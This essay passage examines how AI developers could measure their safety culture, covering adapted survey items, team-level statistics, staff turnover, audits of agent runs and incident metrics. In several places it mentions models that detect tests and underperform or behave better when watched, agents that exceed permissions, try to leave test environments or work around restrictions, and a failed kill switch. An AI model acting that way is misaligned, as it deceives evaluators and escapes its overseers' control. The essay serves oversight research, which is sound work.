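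Some people at AI developers believe that releasing a model early can be the safer choice because it keeps them ahead of less careful rivals. A reactor operator, by contrast, is unlikely to argue that running the plant too hot would make the world safer. An employee who believes early release is safer could strongly agree with a survey item saying that safety comes first and still support rushing a launch. A company that never delays a launch could therefore get the highest score on that item.

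A better question would ask what happened: "The last time a safety test raised a serious concern about a model, did the release wait until someone had resolved it?" Respondents could answer yes, no, no such case, or don't know. The analyst should report the don't-knows separately, because a large share of them, say 80 per cent, would be a useful finding for a company that describes itself as safety-first.

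### Rewriting an aviation question

Broyhill asked aviation staff whether "all personnel can report safety discrepancies without fear of negative repercussions". A developer might change this to "I can report a problem with a model's safety evaluation without fear of negative repercussions".

In aviation, a discrepancy is usually a departure from a written standard, so a mechanic who finds a worn tyre can measure it and point to the manual. A researcher who suspects that a model cheated in a test often has no manual to point to, and colleagues may dispute the interpretation. The report can look like an opinion, or like criticism of the company's whole strategy. People who would report a definite fault without hesitation may be slower to report a suspicion, so agreement with the statement is evidence only about definite faults, which are easier to report.

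"Repercussions" also means something different when a few companies employ most of the specialists and pay them partly in shares. An employer's promise not to retaliate does not remove the fear that other employers will hear of the complaint. The rewritten statement should therefore be split into at least two, one about the respondent's current job and one about finding the next. Events can also change the answers. Mint reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, colleagues who saw them may respond differently to a statement about repercussions.

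A third distinction is who receives the report. According to the index, a Californian law, SB 53, requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Staff may trust that channel but distrust their manager, or the reverse, and a single survey item about reporting would not separate the two.

### Hazards that no borrowed question covers

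Unlike a reactor, an AI model might behave better because it has detected that it is being inspected. The EU code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. Questionnaires from nuclear power and aviation contain nothing about systems that change their behavior when tested, because their writers had no reason to think of it.

The table lists five such hazards, each with a draft question that staff could answer yes, no or don't know. The drafts are examples of the kind of question that is missing, and they would need a panel of experts and think-aloud interviews before use.

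| Hazard | Draft question |
|---|---|
| A model behaves well because it recognises a test | Did anyone check whether our latest model could tell that it was being tested? |
| Staff use a model widely before anyone has assessed it | Did you have access to our latest model before its safety tests were finished? |
| An agent exceeds its permissions and nobody can stop it | Has your team practised shutting down its agents in the past six months? |
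| The company relaxes a limit as a model approaches it | Did the company set the safety limits for our latest model before it had the test results? |
| AI systems do much of the safety testing | Did a person check the safety tests that AI agents ran for your team? |

The fourth hazard has no close equivalent in industries where a regulator sets the limits, because AI developers write their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. A nuclear-industry survey item about following procedures would miss this, since staff could still follow every procedure after the company relaxed its framework.

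These questions form an index, like a fire-safety checklist, so they don't need a high Cronbach's alpha. The company can also check the answers against its records. If access logs show that 900 people used a model before its tests were finished, and only a tenth of them say so on the survey, the company knows how far to trust the survey on that point.

Assembling the panel may be the hardest part. It needs AI specialists, who know the new hazards, and specialists from nuclear power and aviation, who know how organisations come to ignore old ones. Robinson's account suggests that few people at AI developers have the second kind of knowledge. A panel of only AI researchers would probably write poor questions about managers, even if its questions about models were good.

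### Too few companies, so perhaps teams

With nine companies in the institute's index, researchers comparing survey scores with incidents would miss a true correlation of 0.3 nearly nine times in ten. The companies also differ in size, products and national law, any of which could explain a difference in their incidents. A ranking of developers by safety-culture score would therefore have almost no statistical support, even with one or two more companies in the index.

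The statistics are more useful within one large developer, because it has many teams. A company of 5,000 can easily collect enough answers to test whether the survey's items belong together, even after setting aside half the answers for a confirmatory analysis. It can also test whether people in the same team answer more alike than people in different teams.

A typical team is too small to have a reliable average, though. If 6 per cent of the variation in answers lay between teams, as it did between American nuclear sites, a team of ten would have an ICC(2) of about 0.39 even if everyone responded. To reach 0.70, a group would need about 37 respondents. Departments of around 50 people would reach this if three quarters responded, and 5,000 staff would make 100 such departments. That is enough to detect a true correlation of about 0.28 between department scores and some later outcome. If only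 30 of the departments worked on models and the rest did sales, law and so on, the correlation would have to be about 0.49, which is stronger than most published correlations for whole organisations.

Comparing departments can miss a fault at the top, because it affects all of them. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to overrule the group that advises on safety. If leaders misused that power, every department would suffer alike, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. Staff might not know about it either, much as the crew of Snorre A knew little about the planners on land.

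### Shares, careers and resignations

Employees who own shares have a reason to answer favourably even when the survey is anonymous, because a poor safety score reported in the press could lower the share price whoever gave the low marks. One answer among 5,000 barely moves the average, so a purely selfish employee would gain little by lying. But staff who feel loyal to the company, and whose savings depend on it, may not calculate so carefully. This pressure should be stronger at a company whose shares trade publicly, as Anthropic's have since November 2026. A developer could look for it by comparing the answers of employees who own many shares with those of employees who own few, although any difference might reflect seniority, since senior staff tend to own more shares.

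Private interviews might reveal concerns that survey ratings miss, and AI makes such interviews cheap. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (2026) describes a field study at a consulting firm where employees filled in a short survey and then talked to an AI voice interviewer about the same themes. In 20 to 41 per cent of 44 first sessions, depending on how high a rating had to be to count as favourable, the employee gave a favourable rating and later raised a substantive concern. Both can be sincere, so these employees were not necessarily hiding anything when they gave the rating, but an analyst who saw only the ratings would have missed their concerns.

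The researchers also found that employees softened their concerns and held back, depending on how legitimate they thought the exercise was. An AI developer would be tempted to use its own model as the interviewer. Its staff know especially well what the company can record, which could make them more guarded than the consultants in the study.

Fast turnover causes a different problem, which is that a yearly survey compares two largely different groups of people. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week in February 2026, including an Anthropic safety researcher who warned that "the world is in peril". Robinson was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years.

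Suppose a company has 1,000 staff. The 150 most worried average 2.5 out of 5 and resign during the year, while the other 850 average 4.0 and stay. The company hires 1,150 newcomers, who have seen few problems yet and average 4.2. Its score rises from 3.8 to 4.1, although nobody has changed their mind and the people with the most serious doubts have gone. A company can guard against this by reporting results separately for people who answered both surveys, and by sending the same questions to everyone who leaves. If the leavers score much lower than the stayers, the rise in the average is not good evidence that the safety culture has improved.

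### Agents that no survey reaches

AI agents now do a growing share of the research and programming at these companies, but staff surveys cover only the people. Someone who directs twenty agents can describe their own caution accurately but still know little about what the agents did overnight.

Sending the questionnaire to the agents would not help, because training shapes a model's answers and favourable ones would be easy to produce. Asking staff whether they control their agents is only a little better. Before the kill switch failed at OpenAI, employees could have sincerely agreed that they could stop any agent, but only using the switch could test that belief.

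Agents leave a detailed record of their actions, which human employees mostly don't. A developer could draw a random sample of agent runs and have people check how often an agent worked around a restriction, and what the staff responsible did about it. The staff's response is close to what Hopkins means by culture. The sample has to be large. If checkers found no violations in 300 runs, the true rate could still plausibly be 1 per cent, by the rule of three, or 10,000 violations in a million runs. An agent might also behave differently when it detects that someone is monitoring it, so a clean sample is weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary machine.

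### Stand-in measures for AI developers

Incident reports are the nearest thing to accident data. Under the EU code, companies have to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office and national authorities within five days of learning of their model's involvement, and a death within ten. They must keep the records for at least five years, so outside researchers could compare them with old survey scores if they had access. But a company that looks less hard for incidents will report them later and less often. The code partly corrects for this by having companies search police reports, news coverage and research papers as well as their own systems.

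Near misses are more common than accidents, but companies would count them differently. The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, which could be read to cover every safety test in which a model tries something dangerous. One developer might log ten a year and another ten thousand. The count also depends on monitoring. If agents at two companies each make 100 attempts to leave their test environments, and one company's monitors catch 90 while the other's catch 30, the company with better monitoring will look three times as dangerous. Nuclear regulators solved a similar problem by counting shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. Developers would need a comparable unit, such as serious rule violations per 100,000 agent runs, and regular tests of how many planted violations their monitors catch.

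Safety commitments are public, so anyone can check whether a company kept them. The institute describes Anthropic's plan to publish a risk report every three to six months, which will include any cases in which the company missed its own safety goals. These reports will be useful, though Anthropic decides what counts as a miss. A bigger problem with checking commitments is that a company can avoid breaking any by making vague promises or none. Four of the nine companies in the index (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) had no public safety framework of their own, so they had few commitments to break. Companies can also delete a promise before breaking it. Researchers should therefore compare conduct with the oldest version of each promise, and count weakened promises separately from broken ones.

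The number of concerns that staff raise is ambiguous, as it was at the nuclear plants. How quickly someone deals with them is a better measure. Developers covered by SB 53 should already have the dates needed to calculate this, because the law requires monthly updates. Yet all nine companies scored zero when the institute looked for measurements of how well their whistleblowing systems worked, such as how long investigations took and how many people appealed. A zero may mean only that a company published nothing, since the institute gave no points where it had no information. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish yearly whistleblowing statistics, so publishing them is feasible. A company may mark a concern as resolved too soon, so the person who raised it should have a say. An outside auditor could also submit realistic test concerns and time the response, much as companies send their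 own staff fake phishing emails.

Public resignations are the least reliable of these measures, because a company that hires many people who worry about AI has more employees who might resign in protest. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan. A developer with no such employees would never have a protest resignation, even if its safety culture were poor.

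Researchers also need to be careful when comparing any of these measures with the Future of Life Institute's grades, because companies that disclose more get better grades and also appear to have more incidents. A company with good grades could therefore have a longer list of known failures than a company with bad ones, as happened with Norwegian hospital departments and, probably, their notes. Measures that do not depend on openness, such as planted violations and test concerns, would avoid this problem.

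### What a developer could claim from a survey

Survey scores can be valid for one use but not another, so each claim needs its own evidence. The table lists the claims roughly from easiest to hardest to support.

| Claim | Evidence it would need | Could a developer get it now? |
|---|---|---|
| "Our survey covers the main hazards of building advanced AI." | A published definition and list of questions, and ratings from a panel that includes outsiders, critics and experts from other dangerous industries | Yes, within months |
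| "Staff understand the questions as we meant them." | Think-aloud interviews with people from different teams, and few don't-know answers | Yes |
| "The questions on each theme belong together." | Answers from several hundred people to every question, and a confirmatory analysis on fresh respondents | Yes, at a large company |
| "Our staff know how to raise a concern." | A quiz marked against the company's own rules | Yes |
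| "Our staff feel able to raise concerns." | An anonymous survey by an outsider with a high response rate, separate results for safety teams and leavers, and interviews that agree | Partly, because fear may also affect the interviews |
| "This department has a stronger safety culture than that one." | About 40 respondents in each, an ICC(2) of at least 0.70, and similar work | Only for large departments |
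| "Our safety culture has improved since last year." | Higher scores among people who answered both times, and changes in practice that records confirm | Partly, if enough people stay |
| "Our safety culture is better than our competitors'." | The same survey at every company, run by the same outsider with similar response rates, and inspections by people who have not seen the scores | No, because developers share no survey |
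| "A low score warns us of trouble." | Department scores on file before later incidents, missed deadlines or planted-violation tests, and better forecasts than past records alone would give | Not yet, but possible in a few years |
| "Our AI agents work safely." | Random checks of agent records, planted violations and shutdown drills | Partly, but not from a staff survey |
| "Our high score means that a catastrophe is unlikely." | Proof that scores track the steps that lead to a catastrophe, from many more companies than exist | No |
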